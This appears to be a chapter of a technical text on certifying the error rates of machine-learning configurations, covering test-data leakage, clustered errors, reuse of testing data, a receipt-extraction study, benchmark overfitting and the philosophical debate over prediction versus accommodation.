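Cases that appear in both the optimisation and testing data may do little harm. If 50 of the 500 testing cases are also in the optimisation data, the best of 20 unsafe thresholds makes only about one fewer error in the test than it would without the overlap. Testing cases that leak into the training data can do more harm, because a model can memorise their answers. If the model saw those 50 cases in training and gets them all right, a threshold with a risk of 0.10 on new cases passes about 15 per cent of the time, instead of 3.9 per cent.

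Grouped cases cause a different problem. Suppose the 500 testing cases are fields from 100 receipts, five from each, and the errors of any two fields on the same receipt have a correlation ρ of 0.25, perhaps because a smudge tends to spoil several fields at once. With m cases in each group, the variance of the error count exceeds the binomial variance by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

because each case shares some of its luck with m − 1 others. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Here it is 2, so the 500 fields are worth about as much as 250 independent ones. A threshold at the limit still makes 50 errors on average, but it now makes 38 or fewer about 11 per cent of the time. Keeping all the fields of a receipt in the same file stops the receipt from influencing both the search and the test, but it doesn't remove the dependence within the testing file.

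### Three failures in one study of receipts

*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) traces three failures in a system that reads receipts. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 extracts the fields, and a score estimates how trustworthy each value is. The system accepts fields that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Only 49 per cent of the 13,859 extracted fields were right, and the aim was to keep errors to at most 10 per cent of the accepted fields.

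A common rule sets the threshold at the lowest value where (errors + 1) ÷ (accepted fields + 1) is at most 0.10. This add-one rule is meant to keep the error rate within the limit on average, and it has no failure tolerance δ. Gurram randomly split the receipts in half 40 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and measuring the error rate of the accepted fields on the other.

Clustering within documents gave design effects between 1.84 and 2.45. On an earlier set of 6,901 receipt fields, the add-one rule let through 10.5 per cent errors on average, only slightly over the limit, even when the scoring model came from other receipts. A version with separate thresholds for many groups of fields reached 12.2 per cent and exceeded the limit in 78 per cent of splits, though part of that excess came from choosing the grouping by its results.

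Refitting the score did more damage. Gurram fitted a flexible model, built from many small decision trees, on the same half of the receipts that set the threshold. The system accepted 41.6 per cent of fields, of which 12.7 per cent were wrong, and it exceeded the limit in 95 per cent of splits. With separate receipts for the score and the threshold, it accepted 26.6 per cent, of which 9.2 per cent were wrong. A simple score with five inputs showed almost none of this effect, so a team could reuse its data for a long time and discover the problem only after switching to a more flexible model.

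The remaining failure made the system accept too little. A processing step had silently failed and was returning zero for every field, which left only 257 distinct scores, compared with 1,702 in an earlier data set. A threshold has to accept all the fields with the same score or none of them. The smallest group it could accept had 245 fields and an error rate of 11.4 per cent, so no certificate was possible. When Gurram set the same input to zero in the earlier, intact data, the share of fields the system could certify fell from 3.0 to 0.1 per cent.

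The table lists Gurram's repairs from the weakest guarantee to the strongest. All but the first handle fields in three groups, according to how clearly the extracted value matches a place on the page.

| Repair | What it promises | Fields accepted | Errors among them | Splits above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible score from separate receipts, add-one rule | Error rate within the limit on average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
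| Simple score from separate receipts, add-one rule | The same | 21.2% | 9.5% | 35% |
| Exact binomial tests | Each group within the limit with 90% probability, if fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 2.5% |
| Binomial tests with the sample size divided by the design effect | The same, with an approximate allowance for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Tests that count documents instead of fields | Each group's average error rate per document within the limit with 90% probability, if documents are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

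The method in the top row exceeds the limit in nearly half the splits because it keeps only the average just below 10 per cent. Someone who needs a certificate needs a method from a lower row. Only the method in the last row relies on an assumption that suits receipts, and it certified nothing in 19 of the 40 splits.

The bottom three rows also contain a break that Gurram discloses. Gurram refitted the simple score on the half of the receipts that supplied the p-values. This had almost no measured effect, changing the share of accepted fields by at most 0.6 percentage points. Fitting the score on separate receipts, as the proof requires, cut the last row from 6.0 to 0.6 per cent, and a strict reader should use the lower figure. The drop occurred mainly because separate fitting left half as many receipts for the tests.

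Three people also checked 149 fields that the system had accepted and found only two wrong. Gurram attributes the difference to overly harsh automatic labels, since 21 per cent of the receipt fields they marked as wrong were in fact correct. If the same share held among accepted fields, correcting for it would lower a measured error rate of 9.7 per cent only to about 7.7, which would explain only part of the difference.

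### Trying again after a failed test

A team whose configuration fails will usually retune it and test again. New labelled cases are expensive, so the team may want to reuse the same 500. Reusing them is valid if the team agrees beforehand on at most m attempts, tests each at level δ/m, stops at the first pass, and learns nothing from a failure except that it happened.

To prove this, we fix the optimisation data and any random numbers used in the search. Each new choice then depends only on these and on the word "failed", so the attempts form a list k₁, ..., k_m that doesn't depend on the testing data, even if nobody has written the list down.

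The Bonferroni rule applies to this list as to any other, so

P(false certificate) ≤ m · δ/m = δ.

Averaging over the optimisation data and the random numbers completes the proof. The attempts don't need equal shares of δ, so a team that doesn't want to set a maximum number of attempts can test them at δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, which add up to at most δ.

More paths are possible if the team continues after a pass, for instance to keep updating a product. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes the possible histories as a tree that branches at every test result. With m tests, the tree contains 2^m − 1 possible configurations, so five tests give 31. If each test uses 500 cases, correcting for all 31 configurations allows 30 errors per test, compared with 34 for a team that stops at the first pass.

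*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) presents software that applies these rules when testing each new version of a model. If the developers never see the results, the software divides the allowed failure probability, δ, by the number of versions, H. If they see every pass or fail, it divides δ by 2^H. The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the divisor. Estimating the accuracy of 32 versions to within 5 percentage points, with δ = 0.0001, therefore takes 6,279 labelled cases when developers see the results and about 2,500 when they don't. Another mode retires the testing set after the first pass, as in the proof above.

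Feng and colleagues simulated a developer who proposed 50 changes to a model while trying to overfit to 100 testing cases. The developer started with the best possible model, so every change could only make it worse. Although the developer heard only "approved" or "not approved", testing each change at the 0.10 level with no correction for repeated testing approved at least one inferior model in 75 per cent of runs. The corrected procedures kept this to 10 per cent or less. In another simulation, with 15 mostly useful updates, the simplest correction, Bonferroni, approved two on average. The best of their new methods approved 5.5 by passing on unused error allowance and taking account of how similar the models were.

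None of these corrections is enough if the team studies the test errors. Suppose a prompt with a risk of 0.10 makes 50 errors on the 500 testing cases, and the team has agreed on five attempts at the 0.01 level. The team reads the 50 errors and adds instructions that fix 20 of them but change nothing on new cases. The revised prompt makes 30 errors, fewer than the 34 allowed, and gets a p-value of about 0.001, but its risk is still 0.10. The proof fails because the revised prompt was not on any list fixed before the test, since the team would have written different instructions if the testing cases had been different.

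Reading the errors can also lead to real improvements, so a team shouldn't have to avoid it. The team can move the cases it has read into the optimisation data and collect new ones for the next test. Renggli and colleagues' software does this by releasing a used-up testing set to the developers.

### Why public benchmarks held up better than expected

Researchers have tuned image classifiers against the same public test sets for years. To measure the effect, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

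They separated three possible causes:

new error − old error = (old-source risk − old error) + (new-source risk − old-source risk) + (new error − new-source risk).

The first bracket is the bias from reusing the old test set, the second is the difference between the sources of the images, and the third is chance in the new sample. With 10,000 new images, chance accounts for at most about one point. The newest models lost less accuracy than older ones. If reuse explained the rest of the drop, they should have lost the most, because researchers had tuned them against the old test set for longest. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and 1.1 for ImageNet.

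The main cause therefore seems to be that the new images were harder. When Recht and colleagues built another ImageNet test set from the images that human labellers agreed on most, accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original. They acknowledge that reuse could still have lowered every model's true accuracy by the same amount, which their comparison wouldn't reveal.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues avoided the problem of different sources by studying 120 contests on the Kaggle website. Contestants there see scores on a public part of the test set, and a hidden part decides the winner. The two parts usually come from a random split. One contest had more than 35,000 submissions, yet even the best submissions typically lost less than one point of accuracy to overfitting. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or a split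 that wasn't random, including one that used brain recordings from only seven people.

Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons for this resilience. Researchers may ignore small gains and build only on clear ones, which limits what they learn from the test set, much as the reusable holdout does. The models may also be so similar that choosing the best scorer gains little from luck. The networks tested made many of the same errors on CIFAR-10, but the team found little evidence to favour either explanation.

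These results are reassuring for deciding which model is better, but much less so for certification. In the running example, a bias of one percentage point makes a threshold with a risk of 0.10 look like one with 0.09. On 500 cases, this raises its chance of passing from 3.9 to about 15 per cent. The simulated developer in the study by Feng and colleagues also shows that reusing a small testing set can do serious harm when someone is trying to exploit it.

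Another kind of leak has become more important with language models, because their training text may contain the test questions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) encountered this while certifying faster settings for models that write text in blocks. One candidate was a retrained model whose training questions overlapped with the school maths problems that made up about half of their testing data. They dropped that half and tested on the remaining 500 problems, which had not been used to train or select the model. The repair is sound, but the certificate covers only the kind of problem that remained.

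### A sound split can still give an irrelevant certificate

Suppose a configuration errs on 4 per cent of easy cases and 24 per cent of hard ones. If a fifth of the test cases are hard, its risk is 0.08, so certifying it at the 0.10 limit is correct for that mix of cases. If half the cases are hard once the system is in use, its risk there is 0.14. Repeating the test on more data from the old source, even with a perfect split, would not reveal the higher risk.

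A team can tell a broken split from a change in the cases by testing the certified configuration on a fresh batch of labelled cases from the original source. If it does much worse there than in the first test, the split was probably broken. If it does equally well there but badly in use, the cases have changed. It's worth setting aside a small batch for this purpose when collecting the data, because the team may be unable to reproduce the original source later. Even the careful reconstruction by Recht and colleagues produced noticeably harder images.

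Changing how requests are grouped for processing can alter a model's answers even when the cases stay the same, so Lee and colleagues say that such a change requires a new test. Yu and Liu stress-tested their method on new ImageNet images, but they claim no guarantee under such a shift.

### Simulations and repeated splits

A simulation can check a whole certification procedure because the researcher sets the true risks and can count the false certificates. Lee and colleagues simulated five configurations with risks of 0.01, 0.02, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.07, against a limit of 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.10. With 800 cases per trial, Holm's rule certified an unsafe configuration in about 0.03 per cent of 4,000 trials.

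This would catch a gross programming error but isn't a demanding test. A risk of 0.07 is so far above the limit that even testing all five configurations at the 0.10 level without correction would give a false certificate in fewer than one trial in a thousand. A better simulation puts many configurations just above the limit and gives them largely independent errors. In the running example, such a simulation would show the 63 per cent failure rate of choosing and testing on the same data. It should also include the search, the fitting of any scores and the grouping of cases, because the breaks occur in those steps.

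The true risks are unknown for real data, but a researcher can split the data repeatedly, certify configurations on one part and measure their risks on the other. Lee and colleagues did this for 220 combinations of configuration list, risk limit and sample size, with 1,000 random splits of each. The largest family-wise error rate was 0.096, below the tolerance of 0.10. The method can also reveal serious faults, such as leaving out the correction for testing several configurations. For one set of maths problems, the deployed configuration exceeded the limit on the other half in 3.4 per cent of splits with the full procedure and in 17.5 per cent without the correction.

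The figure of 0.096 does not directly measure the true error rate, because the part used to judge a certificate is also a finite sample. Suppose a threshold makes 95 errors in a pool of 1,000 cases, which is within a 10 per cent limit. To pass on one half, it must make at most 38 errors there, which leaves at least 57 in the other half, or 11.4 per cent, so every pass by this threshold counts as a false certificate. When Lee and colleagues judged configurations by their error rate in the whole pool, the largest family-wise error rate was only 0.014. That measure is probably too lenient, because the pool includes the cases used to grant the certificate.

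Repeated splits can't reveal a fault that affects the whole pool. Both halves look equally good if the model saw the pool in training, if the labels are wrong, if the team drew up its list of configurations after studying the pool, or if the pool differs from the cases in use. Lee and colleagues say that repeated splitting complements the proof and doesn't replace it.

Splitting the data field by field can also hide clustering among errors. If a pool of 1,000 fields contains 100 errors, the probability that a random half of the fields contains 38 or fewer of them is the same whether the errors are on 20 receipts or 100. A fixed threshold therefore has the same pass rate for clustered and independent errors under this split. Splitting by whole receipts, as Gurram did, shows the extra variation from clustering.

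### What an auditor should ask for

No check on the final numbers can find every break, so an auditor also needs records of how the team handled the data. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), a study of when to trust an image classifier, provides a good example. Gogulapati split the images into six separate sets: one to train the classifier, one to choose among its saved versions, two to build the scores, one to certify and one for the final evaluation. He set aside the certification images before balancing the other sets by class, so labels played no part in choosing the certification images. The certification covered 315 rules, all fixed before anyone used the certification labels. The saved records show which image went into which set, and they include digital fingerprints of the model and its settings that would reveal a later change.

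Gogulapati admits that saved files can't fully prove the order of events. A team could run the test, change the list of rules and then save a consistent set of files. To rule this out, someone outside the team has to hold the testing labels, or at least receive the fingerprints before the labels are released.

An auditor should therefore ask for:

- the origin and date of every case, with an identifier for its document, patient or other group, and the rule that assigned it to a file
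- the results of a search for copies and near-copies across the training, optimisation and testing data
- a list of everything the team fitted or adjusted, including scores, scaling and label rules, and the data it used for each
- the configurations, their order, the loss, α, δ and the test, with outside evidence that the team fixed them before the labels were released
- a log of every use of the testing data, including failed attempts, and exactly what the team learned each time
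- any labels that changed after the test, and who changed them
- the error count for each group as well as the total, so that the auditor can estimate the design effect
- a description of the cases the system will face in use, and of the changes that would require a new test.

The log of uses matters most, because the other records could look the same whether the certified configuration was the team's first attempt or its fortieth.

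## Should it matter how the data were used, if the numbers are the same?

Two teams want to certify threshold 7 using the same 500 cases, on which it made 38 errors. The first team chose threshold 7 before anyone labelled the cases. The second counted the errors of all 20 thresholds on those cases and chose threshold 7 because it made the fewest. The exact binomial p-value against a risk of 0.10 is 0.039 for both, but only the first team may use it, because the second team selected the lowest of 20 counts. If all 20 thresholds have a risk of 0.10 and make independent errors, the lowest count is 38 or less in about 55 per cent of batches of 500 cases.

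Yet threshold 7 has the same true risk whichever team runs it, so it seems odd that 38 errors could be good evidence of safety for one team and almost no evidence for the other.

Philosophers of science call this the problem of prediction and accommodation. A theory accommodates a result if someone used the result to build it, and predicts the result otherwise. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell argued that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar" (*Prediction versus Accommodation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018).

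### The rule against double use

On the strictest view, data used to build a hypothesis can't also support it. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, gives an example that makes this rule attractive. Creationists who believe that God made the world in 4004 BC can explain fossils by adding that God put bone-like patterns in the rocks. The addition fits the fossil record perfectly, but a similar addition would have fitted any other record.

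The rule also excludes good evidence. Someone who draws balls from an urn and finds that 30 per cent are white can infer that about 30 per cent of all the balls in the urn are white, even though that figure came from the same draws that support it.

Worrall was an early defender of the idea behind the rule, but he rejects this simple version. He imagines a nineteenth-century physicist who already accepts that light is a wave and works out the wavelength of sodium light from a pattern of bright and dark fringes. The fringes strongly support that wavelength if light is a wave, but they give no reason to accept the wave theory. The theory gains support when the same wavelength correctly predicts the result of a different experiment.

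Similarly, the second team's counts are a good reason to prefer threshold 7 to the other 19, but a much weaker reason to think that any of the 20 is safe. The comparison isn't exact, because the lowest count could have been 45, so the counts could have gone against the team.

Alan Musgrave raised the puzzle of the two teams in 1974, as an objection to the rule. If two scientists reach the same theory by different routes, the rule implies that the same evidence may support it for one of them and not for the other. Worrall agrees that this would be absurd. He holds that support depends on whether the theory needed the data to settle a value, and that a scientist who guesses the wavelength by luck gains no extra support for the wave theory. In certification, however, a lucky guess does count, because the p-value is valid even if the first team picked threshold 7 at random.

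### Severity

Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, replaces the rule with a requirement she calls severity. Data are good evidence for a hypothesis only if they fit it and would probably not fit it so well if it were false. When someone has used the data to choose the hypothesis, the probability of such a good fit has to be calculated for the whole procedure, including the choice.

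The first team's threshold would do this well 3.9 per cent of the time if its risk were 0.10. The second team's procedure would produce a result this good 55 per cent of the time if all 20 thresholds had that risk. On this account, the teams have different evidence, because only the first team's procedure was likely to expose an unsafe threshold.

But a severe test can use the same data twice. When someone dented Mayo's 1976 Camaro, the dent led to a suspect car with a matching tail fin. The police had its driver back into the Camaro again, and the perfect fit and the silver paint chips on the fin confirmed that this car had made the dent. The dent was still good evidence after being used to find the car, because an innocent car was unlikely to match so well. Similarly, the second team could have tested all 20 thresholds on the same cases with a Bonferroni correction. That test would be severe,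 but it allows only 31 errors, so threshold 7 would fail.

Nor do new data make a test severe if it starts by assuming that the configuration is safe.

In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) also criticize the severity requirement. They argue that a hypothesis built from data always fits those data, so even a reliable measurement would seem to fail the requirement. Mayo replies that the probability that matters is that of a wrong result, and a good scale rarely produces a wrong weight, even though the weight it produces always fits its reading.

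She concedes that this probability is often hard to calculate, and that there is no general method for calculating it for many kinds of data-dependent choice. This is a strong practical argument for separate testing data, which let the user calculate the probability without describing the search.

### History as a clue

Hitchcock and Sober's explanation is overfitting, or matching a theory to chance features of the data. In their example, Penny Predictor builds a theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator uses all the data to build hers. If we don't know what the theories are or how they were built, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit. But if both propose the same theory, Hitchcock and Sober see no reason to trust it more when it comes from Penny. By that standard, how the two teams used their data can't make threshold 7 better or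 worse, though it might help a buyer compare two unknown configurations.

John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, makes the hypothesis more credible.

In the running example, suppose one of the 20 thresholds is safe, with a risk of 0.075, the other 19 have a risk of 0.10, and their errors are independent. A count of 38 errors in 500 is about 5.6 times as probable at a risk of 0.075 as at 0.10. If the first team picked threshold 7 at random, this result raises the probability that it is the safe one from 5 to about 23 per cent. If the team instead chose it using 500 separate optimisation cases, a method that finds the safe threshold 54 per cent of the time, the probability rises from 54 to about 87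 per cent. Both choices came before the test and both give a p-value of 0.039, so the difference comes from the extra 500 cases.

### The likelihood principle

The opposing case starts from the likelihood principle, according to which everything the data can show about an unknown quantity lies in how probable the observed data are under each of its possible values. A p-value violates this principle because it also counts results that nobody observed, as in the probability of 37 errors or fewer. The correction for the second team also includes the low error counts that other thresholds might have had.

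A Bayesian analysis follows the principle. It starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible risk before the test. It multiplies each of these probabilities by the probability of the data at that risk, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaled values are the posterior, the probabilities after the test.

Suppose that each of the 20 thresholds independently has a 10 per cent chance of being safe, with a risk of 0.075, and otherwise has a risk of 0.10. The odds that threshold 7 is safe start at 1 to 9, and 38 errors raise them to 5.6 to 9. For both teams, the probability that it is unsafe is therefore about 62 per cent. If the errors are also independent, the other 19 counts carry no information about threshold 7, so it makes no difference that its count was the lowest.

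In a 1994 paper on selection paradoxes, the statistician Philip Dawid argued that the posterior is already fully conditioned on the data, so it is the same whether someone chose the quantity before or after seeing the data. Senn (2008) quotes this reasoning in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*.

Dawid was uneasy about the conclusion. Everyone agrees that an ordinary analysis with no correction is wrong after a search, yet a Bayesian analysis often gives nearly the same numbers. In the lecture notes *Selective Inference*, García Rasines asks why the same numbers should become correct when a Bayesian produces them. If they are unreasonable and the likelihood is right, the prior must be at fault.

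### Shrinking the best of 20

A calculation with normal distributions shows how the prior does its work. Suppose the true risks in the pool of candidates are spread around an average of 10 per cent with a standard deviation of τ. A risk measured on 500 cases has a standard error σ of about 1.34 percentage points. For a measured risk x, the posterior average is

10% + (x − 10%) × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²).

The formula shrinks the measured risk towards the average of the pool. It shrinks the risk more when the candidates are more alike, because a low error count is then more likely to be luck. For 38 errors, x is 7.6 per cent.

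| Assumed spread of true risks (τ) | Estimated risk of threshold 7 | Probability that its risk exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely wide | 7.6% | 4% |
| 1.34 points | 8.8% | 10% |
| 0.67 points | 9.5% | 21% |

The top row almost reproduces the uncorrected p-value. A very wide prior here amounts to a belief that the candidates differ so much that luck could hardly decide the winner, although it may look like an admission of ignorance.

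The number 20 doesn't appear in the formula. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, explains that stating such a prior means claiming to know the whole distribution of true values, as if from thousands of enormous experiments. The other 19 counts add nothing to that knowledge.

If the prior is right, the formula corrects for the search without using the number of candidates. The next table applies it with τ set at 1.34 points. The figures are averages over many pools of 20 candidates with independent errors.

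| True state of the pool | Winner's measured risk | Estimate from the formula | Winner's true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks vary by 1.34 points, as assumed | 6.5% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Every risk is 10% | 7.5% | 8.7% | 10% |

In the second row, the prior is wrong and the estimate is too low by 1.3 points. For a threshold chosen in advance, the same wrong prior would cause no error on average, because measured risk, estimate and true risk would all average 10 per cent. Dawid made this point in a later comment on Senn's article, writing that choosing what to study after seeing the data can leave the sensitivity to the prior "enormously inflated".

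### What the other candidates reveal

Few users know the average risk of their pool, and if they don't, the other 19 counts matter. If most of those counts are near 50, the pool is probably poor and threshold 7's count was probably luck, but if most are near 40, its count is more believable.

Senn worked this out in a 2008 article for drug compounds that come in families. In his example, the best compound in a family scores 3 and the others average 1. If the prior treats every compound as independent, the estimate for the best one is 2, however many others there are. If all compounds in a family have the same true effect, the estimate drops to 1.6 with one other compound and to about 1.0 with 99. But if most of the variation lies within families, testing more compounds can raise the estimate slightly above 2. Senn finds it disturbing that so much depends on an assumption that can hardly be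 checked with a single family of compounds.

Even in this analysis, the compound's being the best makes no difference once the analyst has all the scores. The second team must therefore report all 20 counts, because reporting only the lowest would withhold evidence about threshold 7.

### When a Bayesian has to correct for the selection

Senn describes a different case, in which a researcher takes 200 measurements of a single treatment, splits them at random into ten samples of 20, and reports only the highest sample average. A Bayesian must allow for this selection, because all ten samples come from the same treatment.

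The equivalent in certification is a team that tests one threshold on fresh batches of 500 cases until it passes, then reports only the last batch. The team will always have a pass to report, so the pass itself is no evidence that the threshold is safe. Only the error count is evidence, and 38 errors is a narrow pass. Among batches that pass, a count of exactly 38 is about 2.6 times as probable for a threshold with a risk of 0.10 as for one with a risk of 0.075. If 90 per cent of the thresholds in the pool are unsafe, the probability that this one is unsafe is about 96 per cent. If the team had tested a new threshold from the pool on each batch, the probability would be 62 per cent, as calculated earlier.

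Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, drew this distinction in general terms. A Bayesian has to correct for selection if the unknown quantity stays fixed while the data vary, or if the prior is non-informative, meaning designed to add as little information as possible. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian selective inference*, argue that a Bayesian method generally needs a correction to have approximately the right error rates over repeated samples.

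Dawid's argument is sound for a reader who has all the results and a prior that accurately describes the pool. That reader gains nothing by asking why a team singled out threshold 7. His argument doesn't justify taking the 0.039 at face value, because the prior behind that number would usually describe 20 similar thresholds badly. Mayo's requirement is more useful to a customer or regulator who has neither the counts nor a trustworthy prior, because the error rate of a known procedure doesn't depend on either. This reader has to rely on an honest account of how the data were used. *State of the field*, a review of why novel prediction matters, discusses a scientist who passes off an accommodation as a prediction, and quotes the view that this is akin to fabricating results. In certification, the same lie would make a 55 per cent chance of a false certificate look like 3.9 per cent.

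### How many certificates are wrong?

An honest account of how the data were used and a severe test are not enough to calculate the probability that a certified configuration is safe. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 configurations from different teams, each chosen on separate data, and tests each on 500 new cases. 900 are unsafe, with a risk just above 0.10, and about 4 per cent of them pass. The other 100 are safe, with a risk of 0.075, and 58 per cent of them pass. The regulator therefore certifies about 36 unsafe configurations and 58 safe ones, so about 38 per cent of the 94 certificates are wrong.

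The failure tolerance δ of 0.05 still holds. It limits how often an unsafe configuration passes, and here that happens 4 per cent of the time. The 38 per cent answers a different question, which is how often a configuration that has passed is unsafe. A team deciding whether to submit a configuration can rely on the first number. A customer holding a certificate needs the second, which depends on what else people submit:

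| Unsafe share of submissions | Certificates per 1,000 submissions | Share of certificates that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 526 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 310 | 6% |
| 90% | 94 | 38% |
| 99% | 45 | 87% |

The guarantee can't include this second number because the test uses no information about the pool. That is also the guarantee's strength, because δ holds in every row of the table.

A customer who knows the error count can estimate the probability that a configuration is unsafe more accurately than by using the average for all certificates. In the pool where 90 per cent of submissions are unsafe, a configuration that passed with 38 errors has a 62 per cent probability of being unsafe. The probability is 31 per cent with 34 errors, 11 per cent with 30, and about 3 per cent with 25. A certificate should therefore always state the count.

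Testing more cases would not, by itself, help the regulator much. With 1,000 cases per configuration and the same δ, the safe configurations pass 87 per cent of the time, but those just above the limit still pass almost 5 per cent of the time, and about a third of certificates are wrong. Also lowering δ to 0.0025, which allows at most 73 errors in 1,000, reduces the share of wrong certificates to about 4 per cent, but more than half of the safe configurations would then fail.
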